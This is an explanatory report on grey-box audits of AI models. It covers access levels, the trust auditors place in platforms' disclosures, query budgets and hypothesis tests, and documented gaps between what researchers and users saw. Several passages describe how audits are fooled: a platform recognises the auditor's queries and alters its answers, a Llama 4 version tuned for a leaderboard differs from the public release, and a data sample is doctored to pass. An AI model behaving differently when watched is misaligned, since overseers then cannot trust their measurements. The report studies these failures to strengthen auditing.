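# Grey-box audits of AI models: what disclosed assumptions give the auditor and how far they depend on the platform's honesty

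## What an auditor can see: black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system against stated expectations, meant to hold whoever runs the system to account. Many auditors carry out black-box audits, in which they send the model inputs and draw conclusions from its answers without seeing its internals. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read the model's weights and follow its internal computation. In a grey-box audit, the auditor can query the model and also has partial access to it or partial knowledge of it, such as a statement from the company about the type of model it runs. Such knowledge can make the audit cheaper or more precise, but it usually comes from the company under audit, so the auditor's conclusion may hold only if the company has told the truth.

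*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and from third-party auditors such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. The company controls most of what there is to see, which is a basic difficulty for both external and third-party auditors.

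### A lender and its 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide loan applications. The lender is the platform, the party that runs the model and answers the auditor, and the applicants are its users. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a 2026 doctoral thesis on auditing platforms that may deceive, Godinot counts people as users whether they send requests to a model or are only affected by its decisions, and loan applicants can be in either group.

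The auditor wants to know whether the model favours one group of applicants over another. One thousand people apply, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The model accepts 300 from group A and 250 from group B. The demographic parity gap, written μ, is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

μ(h) = P(h(X) = 1 | G = A) − P(h(X) = 1 | G = B) = 300/500 − 250/500 = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

Here h is the model, X an application, G the applicant's group, and h(X) = 1 means the model accepts it. A gap of zero means equal rates.

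*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) expresses the same disparity as the absolute difference between the acceptance rates, and also gives a ratio version, one minus the lower rate divided by the higher. For the lender, the ratio version is 1 − 0.50/0.60, or about 0.17. The choice between them matters most when acceptance is rare. With rates of 3% and 1%, the difference is only 0.02, while the ratio version is 0.67.

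The gap also ignores whether the applicants would have repaid. Measures that account for the true outcome can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same system. Godinot recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of discrimination because its false positives fell disproportionately on black people. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that it was equally accurate across groups. The demographic parity gap is useful to an outsider because it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, with no wait to see who defaults.

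The figure of 0.10 is exact only because it covers all 1,000 applicants. An auditor normally works with a sample or with invented applications, and has to assume that these are representative of real applicants.

### What there is to disclose

A model is a function that takes an application and returns a decision. Suppose the lender uses a linear classifier, which multiplies income, debt and years in employment each by a fixed number, adds up the results and accepts the application if the total passes a cut-off. The fixed numbers and the cut-off are the weights. The model class is the set of all rules of this form, one for every permitted choice of weights. It is written H = {h_θ : θ ∈ Θ}, where θ is one choice of weights and Θ is the set of permitted choices. The training data are past loans with known outcomes, and training searches for the θ with the lowest average error on them. A query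 is one application that the auditor sends to the model to get its decision.

An auditor cannot work out the gap μ from the model class or the training data alone. Some linear classifiers accept everybody, which makes μ zero, and others reject almost all of group B. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can also yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the architecture, the settings and the training method. This is called model multiplicity. They therefore argue that an auditor should have at least black-box access, since only the trained model gives evidence about the particular system that people will face. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor who also has the weights can inspect every component. Disclosures about the class or the data are thus a useful supplement to queries but a poor substitute for them.

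The model may also be only one part of the decision process. The lender might first screen applications for fraud, then score the rest, then send borderline cases to a second model. Godinot uses the word "predictor" only for the whole chain. The 0.10 is a property of that chain, so an auditor who received only the scoring model's weights could not compute it.

### What the auditor can reach, and how

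The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box combine two questions that Godinot separates: what the auditor can access, and how. For the first question, the thesis groups possible disclosures under data, predictions and model. Each column below lists what a platform might release, starting from nothing. The columns are independent, so a lender could release its model's weights and keep its data private.

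| Data | Predictions | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Summary statistics | The decision, accept or reject | Model class |
| Training set | The scores behind the decision | Weights |
| Logs of users' activity | Explanations of decisions | Training objective |

The second question has four possible answers. Under random sampling, the platform draws an applicant at random and returns the record or the decision. Under conditional sampling, the auditor first names a subset, say group B, and the platform draws at random from that. The difference hardly matters when the groups are equal in size. But if group B made up only 50 of the 1,000 applicants, an auditor using random sampling would need 20 draws on average to see one of them, while every conditional draw would produce one. In both cases the platform does the drawing, so the auditor has to trust that it draws fairly.

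Choosing the queries gives the auditor more control. For example, the auditor can write two applications that are identical except for the postcode and compare the answers, even if no such pair of people has ever applied. Full access means holding the entire dataset or the model's weights and examining them without asking the platform for anything further.

In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses queries and sees only the resulting decisions, with nothing from the table's data or model columns. A white-box audit, as Godinot uses the term, gives full access to everything in the table. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) instead defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input), its gradients (how its output would shift if the weights changed) and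 the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). It puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. That division is more convenient for judging disclosures one at a time, so from here on "white-box" refers only to the weights and the internal computation.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the property being audited. Whether a model protects the privacy of the people in its training data depends on how the platform trained it, so Godinot holds that a privacy audit requires access to the training pipeline. To audit fairness, an auditor can in principle work with queries alone, though access to the weights or the training data can make the audit far more efficient.

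### The competing meanings of "grey-box"

"Grey-box" is a much looser term than "white-box", which is itself a little loose. Authors agree that "grey-box" means something between black-box and white-box access, but disagree about what.

Some definitions of grey-box access concern access to the inside of the model. Casper and colleagues define it as limited access to a system's inner workings, such as some of its activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. They take the term from security and software testing, and argue that auditors need deeper access than queries allow. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for finding out what a developer fine-tuned a language model to do, calls the simplest version of its method "graybox" because it needs no deeper access than the model's scores for each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For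 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly. Its grey-box level includes output probabilities and activations, but also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which Casper and colleagues list under white-box access.

In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) use "grey-box" differently. The platform declares facts about the model, such as its family or its training data, and the auditor reasons from them without needing to see any internals. In the running example, the lender states "we use a linear classifier", and the auditor assumes this is true. They also point out that much academic work labelled "black-box" already relies on such prior knowledge. It commonly assumes that the auditor's test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, or that the auditor knows which inputs the system uses. The second assumption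 can be far from true. YouTube's recommender takes in thousands of features, and auditors using fake accounts control only a fraction of them.

A third usage of "grey-box" comes from incident investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, consider a firm that deploys another company's model and must work out afterwards what went wrong. The firm has the logs, the prompts, the documents the model consults and a record of the tools it used, but not the weights or the training data. This is nearly the reverse of the previous usage, and training data are the clearest example of the confusion. Disclosing them makes an audit grey-box for Le Merrer and Tredan, but they belong to white-box access for Dehghantanha and Homayoun and fall outside the box for Casper and colleagues.

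Couteau and colleagues distinguish black-box from grey-box access by how the test inputs are sampled, so the model can be equally closed in both cases. An auditor of the lender could collect real applications, or have a program generate artificial ones from a string of random digits. Sampling is black-box when the auditor can only draw fresh cases, and grey-box when the auditor and the platform can choose the digits that go into the generator. Their protocols use this control to let an auditor check a platform's own evaluation with little effort.

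Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, already wrote of "shades of grey" and counted seven degrees of access, from checklists about the development process to white-box access. Some authors have since relied less on colour labels and described the access itself. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a paper on privacy audits, notes that its field uses "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, and instead describes which training states an auditor sees and what the auditor may alter. Godinot keeps the term "black-box" but otherwise names the exact information the auditor receives.

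In this report, a "grey-box" audit is one in which the auditor can query the model and also has partial knowledge of it or partial access to it. Facts declared by the platform, scores, activations and logs all count. Control over the test inputs does not count, because it reveals nothing about the model. A disclosed assumption is a declared fact that the auditor's method takes as true. The standard example is "we use a linear classifier".

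Like an auditor who relies on declarations, one who reads a score must trust the platform, because the platform supplies the score. Godinot observes that even full access would not wholly remove this problem, because an auditor cannot easily tell whether the system on view is a sandbox, a copy set up for the audit.

### When the auditor and the users see different models

Let h_auditor be the model as the auditor sees it and h_user the model as users see it. Under Godinot's definition, the audit is manipulated if and only if the two give different answers to at least one possible input.

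Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of at most 0.05. The lender's true gap is 0.10, so it should fail. But the lender may be able to recognise the auditor by network address, by the pattern of the queries or because the test cases come from a public dataset. It then needs to change only 25 of its 1,000 answers to the auditor, accepting 25 more of the 500 applicants in group B. The auditor counts 300 and 275 acceptances, computes 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and passes the model, although real applicants still face a gap of 0.10.

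The definition does not include intent. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower one, in which a platform manipulates an audit when it deliberately changes its answers to a regulator in order to pass and leaves its answers to everyone else unchanged. The broad version is more practical for an outsider, who can sometimes show that two sets of answers differ but can rarely show why. Godinot gives two examples and makes no claim about motives. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 optimised to be likable on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but released a different version to the public; Meta never conceded the point. Researchers who studied TikTok through its research interface found that some videos on the website were missing from the interface and that the engagement figures it returned were far too low.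 A software fault could explain the TikTok case, but a study that relied on those figures would still be wrong.

This definition of manipulation applies only to deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same input. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer two people differently without any manipulation, so for such a system the comparison has to use the probabilities of the answers. The definition also covers only answers. A lender that declares a linear classifier but runs a decision tree has not manipulated anything in this sense if it gives everyone the same decision for the same input, yet an auditor whose method depends on the declaration may still miscalculate the gap.

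## The trade-off between efficient audits and trust in the platform

An auditor who accepts a platform's statement about its model saves work, but the statement may be false. Le Merrer and Tredan argue that auditors should rely on as few such statements as they can, and that outsiders should verify the ones they do rely on. Their essay is an opinion piece that builds on earlier research, some of it their own.

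### The case for "dark" assumptions

An audit by queries alone works on any model. If the lender replaces its linear classifier with a neural network, the auditor can send the same applications and compute the same gap. But such audits can need many queries. Le Merrer and Tredan cite a proof by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that checking a model's explanations of its individual decisions takes an impractically large number. A platform can also cheat these audits easily, as a carmaker cheated emissions tests in the "Dieselgate" scandal with a device that cut emissions whenever the car detected a test. Auditors accept these drawbacks because the platform offers them nothing better, so black-box access is, on this view, "more a constraint than a choice".

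Extra knowledge reduces the auditor's work, because once the lender declares that its model is a linear classifier, the auditor can ignore every other kind of model, and each answer rules out many of the remaining linear classifiers. Yan and Zhang used such a declaration to obtain estimates that stay accurate even if the platform later changes its model, as long as the new model belongs to the declared class and agrees with the answers already given. Le Merrer and Tredan regard this as the first rigorous step towards grey-box auditing, though it is not practical for models flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers.

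Each added assumption ties the method to one kind of model, so the auditor may have to start again when the platform changes its system. It also gives the platform one more thing to misstate. Le Merrer and Tredan call the full set of these openings the "audit attack surface", after the computer security term for all the points where an attacker might get in. They give an example from Fukuchi and colleagues, who studied a platform that must hand over a representative sample of its data. The platform can doctor the sample so that it passes a fairness test and still looks genuine, even to an auditor who knows the true distribution of the data.

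They conclude that auditors should look for assumptions that are "as dark as possible", meaning as close to the black-box end as the audit allows. External means, such as a legal power to access data on the platform's servers, should then establish whether the assumptions are true. The essay sums up the trade-off in a figure that runs from black to white:

| | Black-box end | White-box end |
|---|---|---|
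| What the auditor has | Queries only | The model's weights |
| Where trust is a problem | High manipulability | Reliance on disclosure |
| Reach of the method | Generic | Tailored to the model |
| Use of queries | Inefficient | Efficient |

The figure shows two levels of grey-box audit between black-box and white-box. An auditor who knows either the model family or the training data is closer to black-box, and one who knows both is closer to white-box.

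### How large the savings are

Black-box methods can improve, which would reduce how much efficiency an auditor loses by not relying on the platform's disclosures. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) studied how a customer can tell whether the language model behind an online service has changed. Earlier grey-box methods needed the model's scores for possible next words, which only a fraction of services reveal. Earlier black-box methods needed so many queries that continuous monitoring was too expensive.

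The new method sends random inputs, three times each, with the service's randomness setting at its minimum. Most inputs produce the same first word every time, but a few produce different words because the two top candidates are almost equally likely. The auditor keeps those inputs and sends them again later. Even a tiny change to the model can make one candidate clearly more likely than the other, so a shift in the answers is strong evidence that the model has changed. In tests, the method detected changes about as well as grey-box methods did, at one thirtieth of the cost of the next best black-box method. Much of the apparent disadvantage of black-box access for this task therefore came from poorly chosen queries.

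The result does not automatically carry over to fairness, because detecting that a model has changed is a narrower task than measuring how it treats two groups. The method also relies on two assumptions. Its theory uses the way language models turn scores into words, and the customer must be able to turn the randomness down. These assumptions are still very close to black-box, because they concern language models in general and the platform does not have to declare anything about its own.

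The claim that black-box methods are generic also needs a qualification. A method can run on every model and still be uninformative about many of them. *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?* examines plots that show how a model's output moves as one input varies, a popular tool for auditors who cannot see inside, and finds severe limitations when auditors use them to judge fairness. Counting acceptances by group is safer, because the count means the same thing for every model. It is easier to agree that tailored methods age fast. AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

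### Trust in answers and trust in disclosures

"High manipulability" and "reliance on disclosure" both require the auditor to trust the platform, although they look like opposites in the figure. An auditor with queries alone has to trust the answers. If the lender alters 25 of them, as in the earlier example, the measured gap is wrong. An auditor who holds the weights can run the model on all 1,000 applications without querying the lender, but has to trust that the lender actually uses those weights. An auditor in the middle, who knows only that the lender has declared a linear classifier, may have to trust both the declaration and the answers. So reliance on the platform does not simply rise from one end of the figure to the other.

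Le Merrer (2023) notes in lecture slides that research on fairness audits also commonly assumes that the model stays the same between queries. A platform can be wrong about this in good faith, so the auditor depends on the platform's knowledge of its own systems as well as on its honesty. Chauvin and colleagues recall that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded the responses of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. If the company had told an auditor during those weeks that the service was running normally, it would have been honestly mistaken.

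A declaration can also limit how a platform cheats, a benefit of disclosure that the idea of an attack surface leaves out. Suppose the lender declares a linear classifier that uses only income and debt. It accepts an applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000, and another with 50,000 and 30,000. It rejects a third with 40,000 and 20,000, who is halfway between them. No linear classifier can do this, because the third applicant's score is the average of the other two scores, which both passed the cut-off. Either the declaration is false or at least one answer is. An auditor without the declaration would have had no reason to be suspicious. The benefit shrinks as the declared class becomes more flexible, since a very flexible class can fit almost any pattern of answers.

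### Declared, checked and directly obtained facts

The word "access" hides a difference in how the auditor comes to know something. Suppose the auditor wants records of past loans, showing who repaid. There are at least three ways to get them:

- **Declared:** the lender sends a file and says that it is complete.
- **Declared and checked:** the lender sends the file, and an independent expert compares it with the records on the lender's servers.
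- **Directly obtained:** the auditor buys repayment records from a credit bureau.

The auditor ends up with similar data in all three audits, and they would be much the same shade of grey in the figure. But the conclusion depends on the lender's honesty only when the auditor uses the unchecked file. The other two audits can also go wrong, for different reasons. With the expert's check, the conclusion depends on the expert's competence and independence, and on the lender not changing anything after the visit. With the bureau's records, it depends on whether the records are accurate and whether the people in them resemble the lender's applicants.

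Godinot describes his research as a "quest for the minimal assumption beyond the black-box". One method in his thesis uses labelled data that the auditor already has. Another asks the platform to name its model class, which the platform could misstate. The auditor's own information is most useful when the platform cannot see it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a regulator must not rely on a public dataset, because a platform that knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can easily fool the auditor.

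Audits on the spectrum from black-box to white-box therefore differ both in how much the auditor knows and in how the auditor learned it. An auditor with plenty of independently gathered data may depend less on the platform than one who has accepted a single unchecked statement from it. Le Merrer and Tredan's call for external verification is consistent with this distinction, but their figure doesn't include verification.

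### What an unchecked assumption costs

Some hypothetical numbers show how an assumption weakens a conclusion. Suppose a method gives a correct result with probability 0.95 if the lender's declaration is true, and the auditor's credence in the declaration, meaning the probability the auditor assigns to it, is 0.8. Then:

P(result correct) ≥ P(result correct | declaration true) × P(declaration true) = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

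If the declaration is false, which has probability 0.2, the method guarantees nothing. The result might still be right by luck, so the true probability that it is right could be as high as 0.96. But the auditor can guarantee only 0.76, so an audit report that states 95% confidence without mentioning the declaration overstates the certainty of the result.

Each additional assumption a method requires can lower the probability that all of them hold. If a method needs three assumptions and the auditor gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three hold is at least 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7. It is that low when the failures do not overlap. For example, if ten of 100 lenders misstate their model class, a different ten misstate their training data, and another ten change their model halfway through the audit, only 70 satisfy all three assumptions. The probability would be about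 0.73 if the failures were independent, and 0.9 if the same ten lenders were at fault each time. An auditor who does not know how the failures are related can count only on 0.7, before allowing for any error in the method itself.

The same arithmetic can be used to decide when an assumption is worth making. Suppose the lender's answers are truthful, and the auditor can make only enough queries for a black-box estimate that is accurate with probability 0.70. Relying on the declared class raises the assured probability to 0.76, so the declaration is worth using as long as the auditor's credence in it stays above 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Now suppose the method also needs a second declaration, again with a credence of 0.8. The probability that both are true could be as low as 0.6, in which case the auditor would do better with the black-box estimate even if the grey-box method never made an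 error. These numbers support Le Merrer and Tredan's preference for few and dark assumptions.

A credence of 0.8 is hard to justify because the auditor doesn't know how often lenders make false declarations. A lender has more reason to misstate its model class once it learns that the auditor relies on the declaration, and the lenders with the most to hide have the most reason. Suppose again that 80 of 100 lenders declare their model honestly, and that half of those pass the audit. The 20 dishonest lenders have chosen their false declarations in order to pass, and all of them do, so every lender that fails was honest about its model. Of the 60 lenders that pass, only 40 were honest, so after a pass the auditor's credence in the declaration should fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

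An audit that relies on a declared assumption is thus much more convincing when it finds a violation than when it finds none. A lender that fails can hardly object that its own declaration was false, whereas a lender could pass because its declaration was false.

An external check can restore most of the auditor's lost confidence. Suppose an inspector examines all 100 declarations and catches nine out of ten false ones. That removes 18 of the 20 dishonest lenders, leaving 42 that pass, of whom 40 are honest. The auditor's confidence in a lender that passes rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Extra queries to the same lenders, however many, would not achieve this if the false declarations are consistent with every answer. In practice nobody has such precise figures, so auditors may have to use broad grades instead. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework for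 auditing the most advanced AI systems that defines four "AI Assurance Levels".

### How much access an auditor should ask for

Supporters of deeper access can reply that a dark assumption is no use if the audit then misses the problem. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether someone could remove a language model's safeguards by training it further. With access to the weights, the auditor can try this, but queries to the unmodified model would not settle the question, however many the auditor sent.

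Le Merrer and Tredan can accept this, since "as dark as possible" allows whatever access the audit requires. They also accept that many black-box methods are inefficient versions of white-box ones. The disagreement is about what an auditor should do when either of two levels of access would answer the question and the platform may be hostile.

Others defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. Cen and Alur hold this view partly because they consider black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. Le Merrer and Tredan deny this, and the guarantee fails if a platform recognises the auditor's queries. Cen and Alur's recommendation still holds without the guarantee, because model multiplicity is reason enough to test the trained model. Diakopoulos also treats black-box access as the baseline, and would match any deeper access to the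 scope of the audit.

mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a practising auditor, goes further and dismisses all five of the limitations of black-box audits that Casper and colleagues list. It describes their paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Yet the post also mentions private companies that provide the data for audits. An auditor who relies on such data without checking them is trusting a disclosure, even if the model itself stays closed.

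How much a disclosure reveals is also a poor guide to whether an auditor can check it. A statement that the lender uses "a neural network" reveals very little, and no set of consistent answers could contradict it if the network can be large enough. The model's weights reveal far more, but they are easier to check. The auditor can run the disclosed model on 200 applications, send the same 200 to the lender, and compare the answers. If the model is deterministic, a single mismatch shows that the lender's answers did not all come from it. A perfect match is weaker evidence, because the lender may still be using a different model for its customers.

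## Audits that rely on queries alone

An auditor can estimate the gap in acceptance rates between groups A and B even if the lender has declared nothing, as long as the lender answers queries. The auditor chooses an audit set of applications from both groups, sends them to the lender and records each decision. The auditor then subtracts group B's acceptance rate from group A's and compares the result with the largest gap that the regulator allows.

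In Godinot's account, this measurement comes midway through a longer process. The auditor first collects complaints and news reports that suggest a problem, and turns them into a question they can answer with a number. After the measurement, the auditor keeps watching in case the platform changes its model or different people start to use it.

### The cost in queries

With only 1,000 applicants, the auditor could send every application and get the exact gap of 0.10. Suppose instead that the lender serves a very large population, and the auditor draws n applicants at random from each group. Each answer counts as 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how likely the average of n independent answers, p̂, is to miss the true acceptance rate p by t or more:

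P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The auditor wants to know the gap to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The gap is the difference between two rates, so it is enough to know each rate to within 0.025. The auditor can accept a 5% chance of error overall, which leaves 2.5% for each group:

2 exp(−2n × 0.025²) ≤ 0.025

n ≥ ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²) = 4.382 / 0.00125 ≈ 3,506

So 3,506 random queries per group are enough, or 7,012 in total. Because the formula squares the error, halving it quadruples the number of queries needed. To estimate the gap to within 0.025, the auditor would need 14,023 per group.

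These numbers are the same for a linear classifier and a huge neural network, because the inequality makes no assumptions about the model. They apply only if the auditor can draw from each group separately. Otherwise, if group B makes up 5% of applicants, finding 3,506 of its members takes about 70,000 draws.

The figure of 3,506 is also conservative. An auditor who applies Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference between the rates, needs only ln(40)/0.05², or 1,476 queries per group. The usual normal approximation lowers this to about 770, but without the strict guarantee. With any of these methods, halving the error requires four times as many queries.

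An auditor can also save queries by stopping early. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access*, developed a test that lets the auditor stop once the accumulated evidence is enough to establish compliance or a violation. If a lender accepts 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a few dozen answers are enough. Stopping early saves far fewer queries when the true gap between groups is close to the allowed limit.

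### The audit as a hypothesis test

Every estimate has a margin of error, so the auditor needs a rule for doubtful results. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. They express the legal requirement as a function g, which is zero or negative if the model complies. If the regulator allows a gap of at most 0.05 in either direction, then:

g(h) = |μ(h)| − 0.05

The auditor starts from a presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong. The verdict can depend on which presumption the auditor chooses. Suppose the auditor measures a gap of 0.08 with a margin of error of 0.05, so the true gap probably lies between 0.03 and 0.13. An auditor who presumes compliance would pass the lender, because the true gap could well be under the 0.05 limit, while one who presumes non-compliance would fail it on the same answers,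 because the true gap could well be over the limit.

Cen and Alur compare the choice of whether to presume compliance to the burden of proof in law. A company presumed compliant gains by providing as little evidence as possible, while one presumed noncompliant has a reason to provide enough to clear itself. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not state the null hypothesis. A test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it, so if the auditor presumes compliance, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant finding that a fair tool is fair.

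An auditor who presumes compliance may need 14,023 queries per group, rather than 3,506, to catch a lender whose gap is twice the limit. For the lender with a true gap of 0.10, an estimate from 3,506 queries per group will probably fall between 0.05 and 0.15. The auditor can fail the lender only if the estimate exceeds 0.10 (the limit plus the margin of error, each 0.05), which will happen about half the time. With 14,023 queries per group, the margin of error is 0.025, so the estimate has to exceed only 0.075, and it will do so with a probability of at least 95%.

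The auditor must also decide what rate of false accusations to tolerate. Cen and Alur warn that errors accumulate over many tests. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 compliant lenders, each with a 5% risk of a false accusation, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one is about 64%. Repeatedly testing the same data also invalidates the tests' basic guarantees.

### The case for query access as a minimum

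Besides the need to test the trained model itself, Cen and Alur give practical reasons for requiring at least black-box access. Queries reveal less about trade secrets and private data than other kinds of access do. Auditors can test cases that have not yet arisen, even before the company releases the system. They can also use the same procedure for many companies if the systems' inputs and outputs have the same form.

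Cen and Alur also argue that AI suits this kind of audit better than human decision-makers do. To test a firm's recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and have them judge a stack of applications. That would be slow, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences. A model can answer thousands of queries at little expense. AI has less of an advantage on honesty, because the company still controls which answers reach the auditor. Cen and Alur acknowledge this problem at the end of their paper, where their topics for further work include ensuring that the audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

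An auditor also can't learn the developer's reasons from queries alone. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify or drop the weighting. mathbabe replies to such objections that an audit has to establish whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the system should find the cause. That division of labour is reasonable for the lender's gap, but it works less well where intent matters legally, as Cen and Alur note it does in much of US law.

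### What a query-only audit takes for granted

Without assumptions about how the evidence was produced, an auditor using a hypothesis test cannot calculate how often they will wrongly accuse a compliant company. For New York's bias audits, Cen and Alur think the key assumption concerns the distribution of the test cases, and they doubt that the auditor needs more than black-box access. Le Merrer and Tredan are therefore right that a "black-box" audit may already include a good deal of prior knowledge. Extra queries cannot make up for a false assumption, because they reduce only sampling error.

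One such assumption is that the auditor knows which inputs the system uses. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of its existing customers and 30% of new ones, whichever group they belong to. Of the 500 applicants in group A, 300 are existing customers, so the lender accepts 240 of them and 60 of the other 200, a total of 300. Group B has only 200 existing customers, so the lender accepts 160 of them and 90 of the other 300, a total of 250. The gap is 0.10, as before. An auditor who does not know that the system checks for existing accounts might invent applicants who are all new customers. The lender would then accept 30% of both groups, and the auditor would measure a gap of zero. Auditors of YouTube's recommender face a much larger version of this problem.

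The test cases must also resemble the real applicants. Suppose the auditor does know about existing accounts, but takes the test cases from a public dataset in which half of each group are existing customers. The lender's model accepts 55% of both groups, and the gap again appears to be zero. If the dataset instead had 80% existing customers in group A and 20% in group B, the same model would accept 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and the gap would appear to be 0.30.

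Audits can overestimate or underestimate disparities, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that incomplete data are more likely to cause underestimates. It concludes that people should take a worrying result seriously even if the data behind it are imperfect, and it advises against substituting synthetic data. Under New York's rules, auditors may use other test data only when there are too few records from the tool's actual use. But the rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so that part of the analysis leaves out people who did not state it. If the tool treats those people differently, the audit will miss it.

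Godinot has a more basic worry about the idea of a typical user, because the statistical guarantees treat users as independent draws from one fixed distribution that nobody, including the platform, can describe explicitly. Auditors also rely on this assumption when they claim that a result will still hold months later. If the lender starts advertising in a poorer district, the gap may change even though the model has not. Tests for such shifts exist, but Godinot says that in practice they detect only the kinds of change their designers anticipated. The thesis assumes that users stay much the same and focuses on changes the platform may make to the model after the audit.

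Finally, the auditor assumes that the platform answers its queries as it would answer a user's. If it doesn't, even very precise measurements may describe a system that no applicant deals with. The standard analogy is the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road.

### Documented differences between what evaluators and users saw

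Most of the documented cases concern data that platforms gave to researchers, and only one of the cases below concerns a model's answers. But the researchers, like the lender's auditor, assumed that what they received matched what users saw.

Facebook supplied one such dataset, with figures on views, clicks and shares for web links, to Social Science One, a research consortium. In September 2021 the company announced that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users in the country. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis on the corrected data in an addendum to their earlier research note, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is a good reason not to infer a motive from a discrepancy.

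A limit that Facebook had disclosed distorted the result even more. The dataset covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely than other content to be shared publicly. The researchers could estimate the distortion because they had an independent, representative sample without that limit, in which the figure was 2.5%. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention another dispute about Meta, over a study of Facebook's effect on polarisation that the company conducted with outside scientists. Critics found that the recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

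TikTok's research interface has had more varied faults, including missing videos and low engagement figures. In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) had two teams with separate accounts compare it with the public website, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, the interface regularly gave view counts that were too low by several orders of magnitude. It also made mistakes when filtering by account name. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* describes similar problems during the 2024 European elections, with views and shares far too low but likes nearly right. TikTok employees said the company had fixed the count of likes after feedback from researchers. This suggests that at least some of the faults were technical, though it does not explain all of them.

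In the most detailed comparison, *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US presidential election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts through the official research interfaces. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Even for those posts, the interfaces left out much of the accompanying information that the platforms send to users' browsers, including fields that appear to record warnings or limits on sharing.

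The Instagram figure partly reflects a follower threshold that Meta has since lowered. For much of the study period, Meta gave researchers full data only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. Meta later lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers and then to 100, which would exclude 11% and 2% of the posts in the same sample, respectively.

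On TikTok, posts also disappeared over time. By 4 March 2025, about a week after the recording ended, 23% of all the recorded posts and 46% of the political ones were no longer online. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how many the platform had removed and how many users had deleted or hidden. Either way, an auditor who arrived later would get an incomplete picture of what people had seen during the campaign. The study used one account on each platform, and both accounts mostly followed political content, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users.

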